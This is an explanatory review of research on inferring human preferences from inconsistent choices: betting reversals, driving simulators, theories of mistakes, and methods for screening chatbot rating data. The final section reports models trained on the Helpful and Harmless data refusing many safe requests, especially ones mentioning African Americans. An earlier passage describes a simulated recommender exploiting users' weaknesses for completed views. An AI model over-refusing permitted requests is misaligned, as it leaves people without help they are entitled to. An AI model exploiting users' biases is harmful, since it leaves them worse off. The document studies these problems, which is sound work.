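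The reversals persisted even in a later experiment where 14 students received long instructions, had three chances to reconsider and could win real money on a roulette wheel. Six always reversed and five sometimes did. The experimenter then tried to talk the 11 out of it, if necessary by showing how he could use their answers to take points from them indefinitely. Two still refused to change anything. Lichtenstein and Slovic, in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, found the same pattern among casino patrons in Las Vegas.

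An algorithm that learned from the students' choices would infer that many of them prefer safe bets, but if it learned from the prices they gave, it would infer that the same students prefer long shots. It would find little sign of a problem in either case. The prices were especially consistent, since 70 per cent of the students never priced the safer bet higher, and an algorithm looking for random error would take that consistency as high reliability.

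Annotators' choices between chatbot answers may be even poorer guides, since annotators often judge unfamiliar text on subjects they have never thought about. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) distinguishes between preferences that people build sensibly from the context and "non-attitudes", where there is no preference behind the answer.

In *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), 50 people chose the better of two chatbot answers and then explained their choice. Four times per person, the explanation page secretly showed the rejected answer as the one they had picked. They missed 91 per cent of the 200 swaps. One participant had chosen an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, and then praised the other answer as specific and accurate, although it called Lucifer a planet. It is hard to believe that most of them had a strong preference, although some may have trusted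 the page and some gave reasons that fitted their original choice.

Weak preferences do particular harm in training. When Wu reversed the 30 per cent of comparisons in which the two answers scored closest, the reward model lost nearly all of its ability to tell good answers from bad, but it kept most of that ability when the 30 per cent with the widest gaps were reversed instead. Random reversals were hard to detect from accuracy, the usual measure, which fell by only 0.9 percentage points when 10 per cent of the labels were reversed.

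### Drivers and passengers

A person can also have clear preferences that depend on whether she is driving or riding. In *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?*, Basu, Yang and colleagues (2018) had 15 students drive a simulated 9.6-mile route. At a later session, the students rode as passengers while the simulator drove in an aggressive style, a defensive style, another participant's style and their own. The researchers didn't tell them that one of the styles was theirs, and disguised it by changing the scenery and smoothing the steering.

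On average, the students preferred a more defensive style than their own, and nine of the 15 preferred a different style on at least one task. They mostly did not realise this. On each task, 80 to 93 per cent preferred the style they thought was closest to their own, but 46 to 67 per cent were wrong about which style that was.

A car that learned from these students' driving would be too aggressive for many of them as passengers. If it assumed that their driving differed from their preferences only by random error, more hours of recorded driving would make it more certain of the wrong style, because the students drive more aggressively on average than they like to be driven. Asking them whether the car should drive as they do would not help either, since most would probably say yes.

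This was a small study of people aged 18 to 31, in a simulator that did not move. The preference for defensive driving was significant on only two of the four tasks. On one task, which involved changing lanes behind a slowing car, the students' average choice was slightly more aggressive than their own driving. Basu and colleagues conclude that a car should learn how its user wants to be driven in each situation, and that demonstrations are not enough to teach it this.

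### Choices that endanger somebody else

A passenger can be well informed, calm and consistent, and still choose something that puts a cyclist at risk. For example, rolling through a stop sign might save her three seconds and carry a 1 in 1,000 chance of hitting a cyclist. If she counts the time saved as a gain of 3 points and a collision as a loss of 100, her expected loss from a collision is only 0.1 points. The cyclist might count the collision as a loss of 100,000 points, which makes his expected loss 100.

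Her choice contains no error for the algorithm to correct. The algorithm can learn exactly what she wants, but it would be wrong to treat that as the best thing for the car to do. The clips that Dandekar and colleagues used raise the same problem, because the faster driving could have made the car hit a pedestrian, while the person who picked it was in no danger. But their experiment measured the effect of beliefs, not how people weigh a stranger's safety against saving time.

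Laidlaw and Russell (2021), in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, offer a way to detect one form of this problem. They imagine an emergency doctor deciding whether to treat a patient for a heart attack. Let q be the probability that the patient is having one, c the loss from treating someone needlessly and 1 − c the loss from missing a real case. The expected loss is (1 − q) × c from treating and q × (1 − c) from not treating. Treating is better whenever q is greater than c, so the probability at which the doctor starts treating reveals c.

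Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the doctor treats insured patients when the probability of a heart attack is at least 10 per cent, but uninsured patients only when it is at least 30 per cent. These thresholds imply that a missed heart attack is 9 times as bad as a needless treatment if the patient has insurance, but only 2.3 times as bad otherwise. An algorithm that fitted a single threshold with random error to all the patients would estimate a value between the two and treat the difference as noise. If it were also given the patients' insurance status, it would learn to copy the difference. Laidlaw and Russell propose estimating c separately for each group, which would reveal the difference. They warn that systems that learn from human decisions could reproduce racism and sexism.

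### What imperfect choices can reveal

Many choices are good. When Ghosal and colleagues had seven people compare routes on a simple grid, their answers were close to the best possible, though they did worse when they had to demonstrate a route with slippery controls. Even the students who reversed their preferences between bets lost little, since the two bets in each pair were worth about the same on average. Lichtenstein and Slovic suggest that such shortcuts may save effort and usually lead to results nearly as good as those of careful calculation.

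More surprisingly, imperfect choices can tell an algorithm more than flawless ones. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, prove this for a case with only two actions, which the stop sign can illustrate. Imagine three passengers who prefer a rolling stop to a full one by 1, 2 and 3 points. If they never make mistakes, all three pick the rolling stop every time, and nobody can tell them apart. If they make random slips with β = 1, the formula gives a different result for each:

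| Preference for rolling | Rolling stops in 100 choices, no mistakes | Rolling stops in 100 choices, random slips |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 100 | 73 |
| 2 points | 100 | 88 |
| 3 points | 100 | 95 |

The difference matters when conditions change. Suppose a wet road makes rolling 1.5 points worse for everyone. The car should now stop for the first passenger and roll for the other two, but it can tell which passenger is which only from their slips.

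But the algorithm has to know how people make mistakes. If it assumed β = 2 when the true value was 1, it would halve its estimate of every gap, estimate the second passenger's preference at 1 point, and stop when she wanted to roll. If the 88 choices came from a false belief or a passing temptation, they would not measure the strength of her preference at all.

Chan and colleagues found a similar benefit in a driving simulation. A simulated driver wanted to merge between two slower cars, and an algorithm had to infer which of four rewards she had. The rewards differed in how much she cared about her speed. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way under all four, so her driving gave almost none of the information needed to identify her reward. A driver who planned only three steps ahead went off the road to overtake if she cared enough about speed, and her bad driving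 gave about half of that information.

The algorithm made these gains when it had the right model of the driver's fault. When Chan and colleagues had it treat systematic faults as random error, it sometimes did worse than if it had ignored the behaviour and kept its initial guess. A rough model was often enough to avoid this. For example, telling the algorithm that someone was short-sighted, but not how short-sighted, usually worked better than having it assume random error. But all the people in these tests were simulated, each with one fault that the researchers had picked. Real people have several faults at once, and the same detour may mean that someone is avoiding a doughnut shop or hasn't heard that the noodle shop is closed.

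Uncertainty can help in the same way as slips. Nobody would quarantine a traveller whose test for a dangerous disease is certain to be right and came back negative, so that decision reveals nothing about the person who makes it. If the traveller has some symptoms and no test result, the decision depends on how one weighs public health against personal freedom. Laidlaw and Russell prove that an observer can estimate the threshold c to within ε, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, from

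m ≥ ln(2/δ) / (p × ε)

decisions, where p measures how common cases close to the threshold are. If all probabilities are equally common, p is 1, and 74 decisions are enough to find c to within 0.05 with 95 per cent confidence. If close cases are a tenth as common, it takes 738. With no uncertain cases, no number of decisions is enough.

They extend the result to some people who decide imperfectly, such as a doctor who looks only at blood pressure and heart rate. But they assume that the observer and the person both know how probable each outcome was, given what the person could see. The passenger at the hedge doesn't know these probabilities. If she always estimates the risk at a fifth of its real level, she will accept real risks of up to 15 per cent to save three seconds. The observer will then conclude that she loses 20 points in a collision instead of 100, however many crossings he watches.

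## By what standard can a choice be called a mistake?

The passenger at the hedge puts the risk of a collision at 1 per cent when it is 5 per cent. Most people would call her rolling stop a mistake, but an engineer can show that it is one only by comparing it with something else, such as the accident records, what she would choose after reading them, or the traffic code. These standards can conflict. If she read the records and still wanted to roll, her stop would be a mistake under the traffic code but not by the standard of her informed choice.

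### Revealed and informed preferences

The economist Paul Samuelson developed the theory of revealed preference from 1938. If a shopper buys one basket of goods when she could have afforded another, she reveals that she prefers the first. Samuelson wanted to explain demand from purchases that anyone can observe, without guessing how much satisfaction people get from them. In his theory, a single purchase cannot be a mistake. An observer can find only an inconsistency, such as the shopper later buying the second basket when she could have afforded the first, and even then he cannot use the theory to determine which purchase was wrong.

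*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) accepts revealed preference as an often reasonable approximation, but points out that people who fail to reach a goal did not necessarily want to fail. Inconsistent choices, however, are not always mistakes. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) proves that a person who must choose between options she cannot compare will look irrational to a machine, because she may answer differently each time.

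John Harsanyi, another economist, distinguished the preferences people show from their true preferences, which he defined as those they would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest possible care and were in a state of mind suited to rational choice. The philosopher Richard Brandt similarly proposed that a desire is rational if it would survive repeated, vivid exposure to the relevant facts.

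Rolling at the hedge is a mistake by either standard if the passenger would stop once she knew the risk. This is close to what people usually mean by a mistake, and her choice is judged by her own values. But nobody can observe her true preferences. An engineer can supply one missing fact and ask her again. He cannot give her perfect reasoning or a calm mind, so he has to estimate what she would have chosen with both.

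*Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) describes several ways economists make such estimates. In one, Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin infer people's beliefs from the bets they accept, compare those beliefs with real frequencies, and work out what they would have chosen if their beliefs had been true. In the passenger's case, her bets on traffic at the hedge would reveal that she believes the risk is 1 per cent, and the corrected choice would be to stop.

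Han Bleichrodt and colleagues propose a more ambitious method for cases such as a doctor choosing a treatment for an unconscious patient. The patient once answered survey questions about risky treatments, but the answers contradict one another. The doctor fits a model that includes typical distortions, such as giving losses extra weight, then removes the distortions and uses the rest of the model to choose a treatment. This works only if the extra weight on losses was a distortion, because if the patient simply minded losses more, the doctor has removed part of what the patient wanted.

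### Respecting choices, except the confused ones

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, try to keep choice as the standard without guessing what an ideal version of the person would do. They say economists can respect choices either as evidence of some deeper aim or simply because the person made them, and they take the second view.

Bernheim and Rangel separate the options from the circumstances of choosing, such as the time of day, the wording of the question or which option is the default. A person unambiguously chooses one option over another if she never picks the second when the first is available. If the passenger always picks a full stop over crossing at full speed, whenever and however anyone asks her, she unambiguously chooses stopping. But if she picks rolling over stopping when asked on a rushed morning, and the reverse when asked the evening before, her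 choices don't rank rolling against stopping. Bernheim and Rangel accept that result.

Bernheim and Rangel explain why asking her which of her two answers should count would not settle the matter. She would have to give her ruling before the drive, at the same comfortable distance as her evening answer. Some people will say that this distance protects her from temptation, and others that she appreciates what being late means only on the morning itself. Her ruling cannot decide between these views because it is made at that distance. It is also just another choice, which a further ruling could overturn.

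They do allow an observer to set aside a choice if there is evidence that the person misunderstood her options, for example because her attention or memory failed or because she forecast the consequences wrongly. They define a mistake as a choice that is suspect in this way and that contradicts the choices she makes when there is no such evidence. Their example is American visitors to Britain, who often look only to the left before stepping into the road, although the traffic comes from the right. An observer can call this a mistake without a theory of what the pedestrians truly want, because they wait for the traffic to pass when they notice it.

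The same test works at the hedge. If the passenger prefers to stop once she has seen the real risk, her earlier choice to roll was a mistake, and if she still prefers to roll, it was not. This is probably the most usable definition an engineer could adopt, but it covers only misunderstandings. A passenger who understands the risk and rolls because she is late has made no mistake in this sense. Somebody also has to decide which situations are suspect. Bernheim and Rangel would like to base that decision on evidence from psychology and neuroscience. Until that evidence is available, they rely on cases where reasonable people tend to agree.

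### Is there a true preference to find?

Infante and colleagues object to the assumption, behind much of this work, that people have consistent underlying preferences that errors of reasoning distort. They call the attempt to recover those preferences "preference purification", a term they take from the philosopher Daniel Hausman. In their view, this approach treats a person as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell, and economists have not explained how this inner agent reasons or why its preferences would be consistent.

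In one of their examples, students who received a coffee mug and could sell it back valued it at a median of $7.12, while others, who could choose between a mug and money, valued it at $3.12. Both groups could go home with either a mug or cash, so the difference looks irrational. But it doesn't show that $7.12 is too high or that $3.12 is too low, so an algorithm designed to correct the error would have no target value.

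Infante and colleagues contrast this with energy tariffs. Several suppliers sell exactly the same electricity, and customers often fail to pick the cheapest because the tariffs are complicated. They accept that it is reasonable to call this a mistake, since almost everyone would rather pay less for the same thing. The size of the bill does not depend on how the customer sees it, whereas the choice between an apple and a chocolate bar has no such independent standard.

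Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who argue that governments and firms should steer people towards better choices, define bad decisions as those people would not make with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control. Infante and colleagues imagine SuperReasoner, who has all of these but is otherwise like an ordinary man called Joe. Joe is more likely to take the cream cake if it is at the front of the cafeteria counter. SuperReasoner could be too, because knowing every fact about cake does not tell him how much he wants some today, and if the sight of it makes him want it, he has not reasoned badly. Infante and colleagues argue that it is wrong to blame errors of reasoning when choices vary with their setting.

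*The Econ within or the Econ above?* (Beck 2023) defends purification without relying on the inner agent. It distinguishes procedural rationality, which is roughly about reasoning well, from structural rationality, which is about whether a person's attitudes fit together, and argues that structural rationality is enough to make sense of purification. That may answer the charge of bad psychology, but it doesn't help much with the mug, because the two valuations would fit together equally well at $3.12, $7.12 or $5.

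### One driver, three explanations

The economists assume at least that people are trying, more or less competently, to get what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann show how much depends on that assumption. They split a person into a reward and a planner. The planner is whatever turns the reward into behaviour, including all the person's biases. They ask whether an observer who knows the behaviour can work out the reward and the planner.

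Take a driver who rolls through the stop sign when the crossing is empty and stops when another car is in sight. Rolling saves her three points of time, and with another car about it also carries a 5 per cent risk of losing 100 points. Her net score for rolling is then +3 at an empty crossing and −2 in traffic, and stopping scores 0. At least two other accounts fit her driving equally well:

| Account of the driver | Rolling, empty crossing | Rolling, traffic | Stopping | How she chooses |
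|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | +3 | −2 | 0 | Takes the highest score |
| Perfectly anti-rational | −3 | +2 | 0 | Takes the lowest score |
| No preferences | 0 | 0 | 0 | Follows the rule "roll if empty, otherwise stop" |

All three drivers behave the same way, but a car built to serve them would behave differently depending on which account it used. With the first, it would drive as she does. With the second, it would stop at empty crossings and roll into traffic. Under the third, all behaviour is equally good, so the car could do anything.

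More observation will not rule out the second account, even though it is absurd. If she stops at the hedge too, an observer can keep all three accounts by adding a negative score for rolling there to the first, a positive score to the second, and another clause to the rule in the third. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what she would do in every situation, so there is nothing left to observe. This is a deeper problem than the one Cao and colleagues studied, because their observer already knew how the person chose.

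The Bradley-Terry formula has the same ambiguity when it includes β, the number for how reliably a person chooses. The passenger's 73 votes in 100 for rolling fit a β of 1 with rolling ahead by 0.99 points exactly as well as a β of −1 with rolling *behind* by 0.99 points. Both versions have the same held-out accuracy on any set of comparisons. Engineers never get the second version because they set β to a positive number before fitting the model.

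When several theories fit the same evidence, scientists usually prefer the simplest, a principle called Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an account's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. The anti-rational account is hardly longer than the rational one, because it only adds two minus signs. The account without preferences needs only her rule and a zero, and no correct account can be much shorter, since each has to reproduce her rule.

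A sensible account of a real person is probably much longer. It has to include that she underestimates risk at hedges, by how much, whether she does so more when she is tired, and similar details for every other bias. The simplest account in which she is rational leaves all this out by giving a point to whatever she does. In that account, she rolled at the hedge because she wanted to, and none of her choices are mistakes. A preference for simplicity therefore favours accounts that contain no mistakes or no preferences.

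These claims are not all equally well proved. The proof that opposite accounts fit equally well takes only a line or two. The claims about simplicity depend on choosing a reasonable programming language, since a contrived one could make any account short. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that sensible accounts are long. The case against simplicity holds without that conjecture, because the two minus signs add little length in any ordinary language.

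They also relate the problem to an earlier result on corrupted rewards. Without assumptions about how the person plans, any policy the machine follows will have at least half the largest possible regret under some reward that fits her behaviour. For example, if rolling could be either 3 points better or 3 points worse than stopping, and nothing shows which, a car's safest policy is to toss a coin. In either case, it then scores 1.5 points less on average than the better option.

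### What added assumptions do

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer has to add "normative assumptions" about what a person is likely to want or what counts as acting sensibly. These cannot come from observing her behaviour. Setting β above zero is one such assumption, and it rules out the anti-rational driver. Assuming that drivers generally dislike crashes has much the same effect.

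*The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (Gorman and Armstrong, 2022) gives other examples: that someone who is red in the face and shouting insults is probably angry, and that this is bad; that moral values matter more than tastes; and that people would want to be rid of their unconscious prejudices. Some of these seem too obvious to write down, and programmers may build them in without noticing when they correct an "obvious" error in the data. Gorman and Armstrong think a complete list would be far too complicated to write by hand.

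People often agree when they judge one another's mistakes, even without a written list of what counts as one. Armstrong and Mindermann take this as a sign that people share assumptions. But they also cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and other work in which people disagreed about the rational answer to a puzzle about gambles and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. So an engineer who builds in her own sense of what is reasonable may be building in assumptions particular to her culture.

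### Can a machine learn people's biases?

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested how few assumptions a learning system needs. They used a neural network as the planner so that it could learn from data how a person turns a reward into behaviour, whatever the person's biases. One version trained the network on 7,000 tasks with known rewards, then inferred the rewards behind the behaviour in 1,000 others. The second version, which had no known rewards, began with a network that imitated a rational planner, then adjusted the network and the rewards together until they fitted the behaviour. Both versions assumed that a person plans in the same way in every task.

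Simulated demonstrators moved through small mazes with seven squares that added or subtracted points. They were short-sighted, easily tempted, overconfident, underconfident or rational, with and without random slips. Shah and colleagues measured the share of the available reward that a perfect planner would collect using the inferred reward. The version with known rewards averaged 89.5 per cent, and the version that began by assuming a rational demonstrator averaged 86.4 per cent. The same kind of network averaged 79.7 per cent if it assumed random slips and 67.0 per cent if it assumed perfect choices.

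So learning the biases was better than assuming the wrong ones, but a neural network plans only approximately. For a rational demonstrator, an exact calculation recovered 98.1 per cent of the reward, while the learned planners recovered about 87 per cent. Shah and colleagues concluded that the loss from approximation outweighed the benefit of learning the biases. Their full results are more mixed. The exact calculation beat both learned planners for all six demonstrators without random slips, even the biased ones, but it averaged only 71.9 per cent overall because it recovered less than 10 per cent for two of the demonstrators who did slip.

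When they left out the rational starting point, the inferred rewards were nearly worthless, at 2.6 per cent. Yet this version was better at predicting what the rational demonstrator would do in new mazes. It got 72.4 per cent of the moves right, compared with 63.6 per cent for the version that began as rational, so an engineer who looked only at held-out accuracy would have picked it. Its account of the demonstrator was the kind Armstrong and Mindermann warned about, which fits the behaviour but reveals almost nothing about what the person wants.

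Later work has largely overcome the planning problem. In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) drop the planner and train a network to infer rewards directly from behaviour, using many examples with known rewards. On the 2019 mazes, it came close to the maximum for every type of demonstrator. It also learned to move objects with a simulated robot arm from gestures that reached towards the goal without picking anything up. A policy trained on the inferred reward brought the object 82 per cent of the way to its goal on average, compared with 90 per cent for one trained on the true reward. Methods that imitate the demonstrator made no progress.

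The method requires known rewards, and the behaviour it is used on must resemble the behaviour it was trained on. In these experiments, a simulator supplied the rewards. A real passenger's true rewards are unknown, so somebody would have to decide what she wanted on each practice drive, and the network would learn that person's idea of a mistake. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) relaxes a different assumption of earlier work, that a person's way of choosing stays the same over time, and infers preferences from someone who is still learning.

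*From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines the limits of what an observer can learn from choices alone. A commuter might have two routes, one quick on 80 per cent of days and the other on 60 per cent, but notice only half of the quick days. The routes would then seem quick to her on 40 and 30 per cent of days, and her choices would look exactly like those of an unbiased commuter whose routes really were quick that often. Biechy and colleagues prove that, for fixed filters like hers, an observer who sees only the choices can do no better than guess which commuter made them. In their simulations, standard classifiers and the theoretically best rule were right 50 per cent of the time.

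An observer can expose some biases by interfering. A person with confirmation bias discounts bad results from an option she already believes in. If the observer makes that option fail repeatedly, she keeps choosing it after an unbiased person would have given it up. In simulations, 16 forced failures in a row separated the two types almost completely. Biechy and colleagues say that this is far too disruptive for real use and that systems should never fabricate outcomes. Forced failures also would not expose the commuter's bias, since her filter affects only the good days. Even when the test works, it depends on an assumption about how an unbiased person responds to failure.

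An accurate model of somebody's mistakes is as useful for exploiting them as for correcting them. A simulation by Gorman and Armstrong illustrates this, though its numbers are invented. In it, a system recommends one video a day, and a user's chance of watching to the end depends partly on her preferences and partly on her weakness for tricks such as cliffhangers. When the system had information on both and chose videos to get completed views, users finished 77 per cent of them but were worse off than if they had done something else, with an average score of −2.4. When it had the same information but chose the videos users would most enjoy, they finished 46 per cent, and the average score was about +3.

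### Where a check gets its standard

Behaviour alone cannot supply a standard, so every check that overrules a choice needs one from elsewhere. The standard can be the person's own later judgement, facts about outcomes that do not depend on her opinion, or a rule set by someone else. Checks often combine these standards. For example, OpenAI's promises after the sycophancy failure relied on both users' long-term satisfaction, which is a later judgement, and the company's own published rules.

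Later judgement is the least paternalistic standard because it leaves the decision with the person whose preferences are at stake. But a person's later judgement is not always better. Infante and colleagues describe an experiment in which workers chose a snack for the following week and were more likely to pick an unhealthy one if they chose in the late afternoon, when they were presumably hungrier. An engineer who asked them at five o'clock to confirm a morning choice would have recorded some changes as corrections when they were only due to hunger. People may also endorse whatever they think they chose, as most of Wu's participants did when he switched their answers. And a passenger who has rolled past the hedge a hundred times without a crash will probably say, on reflection, that she was right.

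Facts about outcomes avoid this problem. The collision rate at the hedge is 5 per cent whatever she thinks, just as one electricity bill is lower than another. But facts settle the matter only when everyone agrees on what to count. Accident records can be used to correct her estimate of the risk, but not to decide how many seconds of delay are worth accepting to avoid a collision. Using measures of people's satisfaction to decide this raises other problems. Infante and colleagues note that people's reports of their happiness depend on what they happen to be thinking about, and Bernheim, writing alone, argues that attempts to measure well-being directly run into serious conceptual difficulties.

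An outside rule, such as the duty to stop, is the easiest standard to apply because it needs no theory of what the passenger wants. It is also the only one of these standards that protects the cyclist when the passenger is well informed and would never regret her choice. But breaking a rule is not the same as making a mistake. The rule may be a poor one for the place or the weather, and the people who wrote it may have had biases of their own. It also does not cover most of what a car or a chatbot has to decide, such as how briskly to pull away or how frank to be.

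## How can choices be screened before a machine learns from them?

For decades, survey researchers have had to ask whether people's answers reflect real opinions. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that when people answered the same political questions months apart, their answers on several issues had little relation to their earlier ones. Many apparently had no view and answered to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that the same thing often happens when people rate chatbot answers, and that developers should check for it before training on the ratings.

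Most of the survey researchers' tests change a detail that should not affect the answer, then check whether the answer changes. These tests don't require anyone to decide what the passenger ought to want, which avoids much of the trouble over standards. But they can detect only unstable answers, so they would miss a mistake that someone makes consistently.

### Asking again later

The simplest test is to ask the same person to make the same choice again on another day. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people compared pairs of chatbot answers to their own questions, one written with access to stored facts about them and one without. Ten of them came back three days later and judged 75 pairs again, without seeing their earlier choices. They picked the same answer 68 per cent of the time, with a rate of 74 per cent where they had first called one answer much better and 59 per cent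 where they had called it slightly better. The researchers therefore built and tested their reward model on strong preferences only, leaving 291 of 821 usable judgements.

A single answer is more reliable than these figures suggest, because a mismatch can come from either of the two answers. If a person gives their usual answer with probability q, two answers match with probability q² + (1 − q)². A match rate of 0.68 then means that q is 0.8, assuming q is the same for every pair.

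The formula also shows that it takes many more questions to separate random answers from mild preferences than from strong ones. The passenger who picks the rolling stop 73 times in 100 will repeat her answer only 61 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for somebody who tosses a coin. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating at least 15 to 20 questions per person. On 20 questions the passenger would match herself about 12 times, and a quarter of coin-tossers would match themselves at least that often.

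People may also have good reasons to change an answer. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked 404 people which of two imaginary patients should get a kidney. Each person attended three to five sessions of 60 choices, and six of the choices came back twice in every session. On average, people changed between 6 and 20 per cent of their repeated answers, depending on the choice. A model fitted to each person's choices had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the least stable group than for the most stable.

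People were more likely to change a choice when they found it hard, when they took more facts about the patients into account and, to a smaller extent, when they thought for longer. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024), which repeated similar choices on ten occasions over two weeks, also linked stability to difficulty. A developer who kept only the steadiest people would therefore tend to keep those who follow one simple rule and lose some who weigh several considerations.

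Some participants relied on fewer facts in later sessions. They may have been tired or may have worked out what mattered to them, and Keswani and colleagues say that choices alone cannot show which. Interviews can sometimes show the reason for a change. In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), an interviewer asked two people for their reasons, and they changed their minds about whether a patient's dependants should count. Another had said working hours shouldn't matter, then began to use them as a sign of how well the patient would live after the transplant. A repeat test would count all three as unreliable, even though they had thought harder about their later answers.

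### Changing the words, the order or the criterion

A rewording test checks whether a person gives the same judgement when the question is worded differently. An engineer could ask the passenger whether she wants to save three seconds at the sign, and later whether she would accept a three-second delay for a full stop. If her preference changes, the wording has affected it. It is difficult to write two versions that mean the same thing. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that asking whether an answer is "accurate" is different from asking whether it is "accurate and complete", so somebody could reasonably say yes to one and no to the other.

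The engineer tests for order effects by showing the same two clips again with their positions swapped. This catches people who mostly pick the clip on the left, or who judge everything against the first thing they see. Software can also swap positions at random throughout, so a preference for the left doesn't favour either option on average.

None of these tests show whether raters understand the question the same way. One rater may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third practical. Each can be perfectly consistent, and a developer who looks only at their disagreement will think they have different values. Statisticians can check for differential item functioning, where groups answer a particular question differently even though their members otherwise answer alike. Interviewing raters about how they read the criterion is more direct. If the wording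 is the problem, the developer should rewrite the question, since training a separate reward for each group would preserve the misunderstanding.

### Four kinds of answer

Ghafouri and colleagues sort answers into four types by how much they reveal about what a person values. They illustrate the types with PRISM, a dataset in which people scored chatbot replies on a scale of up to 100. The researchers looked for cases where one person's scores for identical replies, from the same model to the same message, differed by at least 15 points. They found 44 such cases and read each one to classify it.

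| Type | What lies behind the answer | Example | Share of the 44 | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No preference | A routine reply to "Hello", scored 10, 50 and 100 | 57% | Leave out or give less weight |
| Constructed preference | A judgement put together on the spot | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model, scored 87 and 54 | 32% | Ask in a better way and interpret with caution |
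| Measurement artefact | Confusion or inattention | A reply that merely repeated the user's message, scored 47 and 1 | 9% | Repair the task or screen the raters |
| Genuine preference | A real attitude, perhaps still unsettled | A reply agreeing with a political statement, scored 63 and 85 | 2% | Use for training |

The shares cover only answers already found to be inconsistent, so they do not mean that 2 per cent of all ratings are genuine. They also depend on the researchers' view of what anyone could care about. The researchers put all 18 inconsistent scores for greetings, thanks and the like in the first row because they could think of no preference that would explain them. The rate of inconsistency in PRISM is also uncertain. In the main analysis, 20 per cent of 683 pairs of near-identical items had scores at least 15 points apart, but in a wider pool of about 44,000 pairs, 55 per cent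 did.

Their other dataset comes from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of the same 150 chatbot requests from 0 to 100. Li and colleagues deliberately included many borderline requests. Nobody rated a request twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues compared seven pairs of similar ones. For the three pairs that asked for the same thing in different words, a person's two ratings were more than 30 points apart 17 per cent of the time. In the most extreme case, one person gave 100 to one request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to the other.

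Averaging removes some of this inconsistency. For two versions of a question about finding weaknesses in software, 22 per cent of people gave ratings more than 30 points apart, but the differences went in both directions and the averages were 48 and 49. For the reactor requests, 24 per cent gave ratings that far apart, and the averages were 80 and 65 because the wording shifted ratings mostly in one direction. Adding more raters would not bring those two averages together.

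### What happens when inconsistent raters are removed

The most striking result in the paper is that filtering out inconsistent raters flipped the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful for 18.6 per cent of the PluriHarms requests. This result uses a different measure of inconsistency. For each person and each theme, such as privacy or self-harm, Ghafouri and colleagues calculated

inconsistency = variance of the person's ratings within the theme / variance expected for random requests rated by the same person

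A value well below 1 means the person rates requests on the same theme similarly, while a value near 1 means the theme does not help predict the rating. The researchers split the raters at the median value, then repeatedly drew panels of five and counted a request as harmful if most of the panel rated it above 50. The more consistent half gave ratings 13.2 points higher on average, so removing the other half made the verdicts stricter.

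The filter's effect is probably smaller than 18.6 per cent. In the paper's more detailed count, 17 of the 150 verdicts (11 per cent) flipped when panels came only from the consistent half of the raters instead of from everyone, and 11 flipped when panels came only from the inconsistent half. The 18.6 per cent seems to be the sum of the two counts, since 28 out of 150 is just under 19 per cent. With so many borderline requests, some verdicts would also flip if the raters were split at random.

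A more serious objection to the measure itself is that filtering on it could remove some of the people who read most closely. The requests range from harmless to plainly dangerous, so a careful rater might give 5 to one question about privacy and 90 to another. Her ratings would vary widely within the theme, and she could look less consistent than somebody who gives every privacy question 70 without much thought. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether this filtering would improve a reward model.

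Their case for repeating and rewording questions does not depend on that result. One of the cheapest checks, repeating 5 per cent of the questions, adds $250 to a $5,000 budget in their example. They estimate an extra 15 to 25 per cent for a programme that includes rewording, and 50 per cent or more for one with full retests, comparisons between groups and interviews.

### Auditing the data and the raters

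Researchers can also check a finished dataset by reading it. Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues did this in *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (2024) for Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset, which developers have used to train more than 200 models. For the harmless part, workers tried to provoke a model into harmful answers, then judged which of two answers was more harmful. Anthropic gave them no definition of harm because it wanted varied data. Their prompts ranged from questions about violent crime to one asking what the model would write in alphabet soup.

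The auditors labelled 4,200 of the answers that workers had preferred as less harmful:

- 11.8 per cent were acceptable, because the model refused or explained what was wrong with the request.
- 44.5 per cent were harmless only because the model had failed, for example by repeating the question or producing nonsense.
- 43.7 per cent were harmful, and had won because the alternative was worse.

The workers may have made the right choice every time. Somebody who would reject both answers can record only which one is less bad, and she would do the same if asked again, so repeat questions would not reveal the problem. Asking whether the better answer is good enough would. (The auditors labelled each conversation only once, and another reader might have drawn some of the lines differently.)

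The auditors then trained three older language models that lacked extensive safety training. GPT-2 large refused almost nothing when trained only on the helpful part of the data. When trained on the whole dataset, it refused 61 per cent of unsafe requests but also 34 per cent of safe ones. On a separate set of safe questions about discrimination, it refused 92 per cent of those that mentioned African Americans and 20 per cent of those that mentioned older people. When the auditors removed training examples whose prompts named any of 50 social groups, refusals fell to 23 per cent for safe requests and 49 per cent for unsafe ones.

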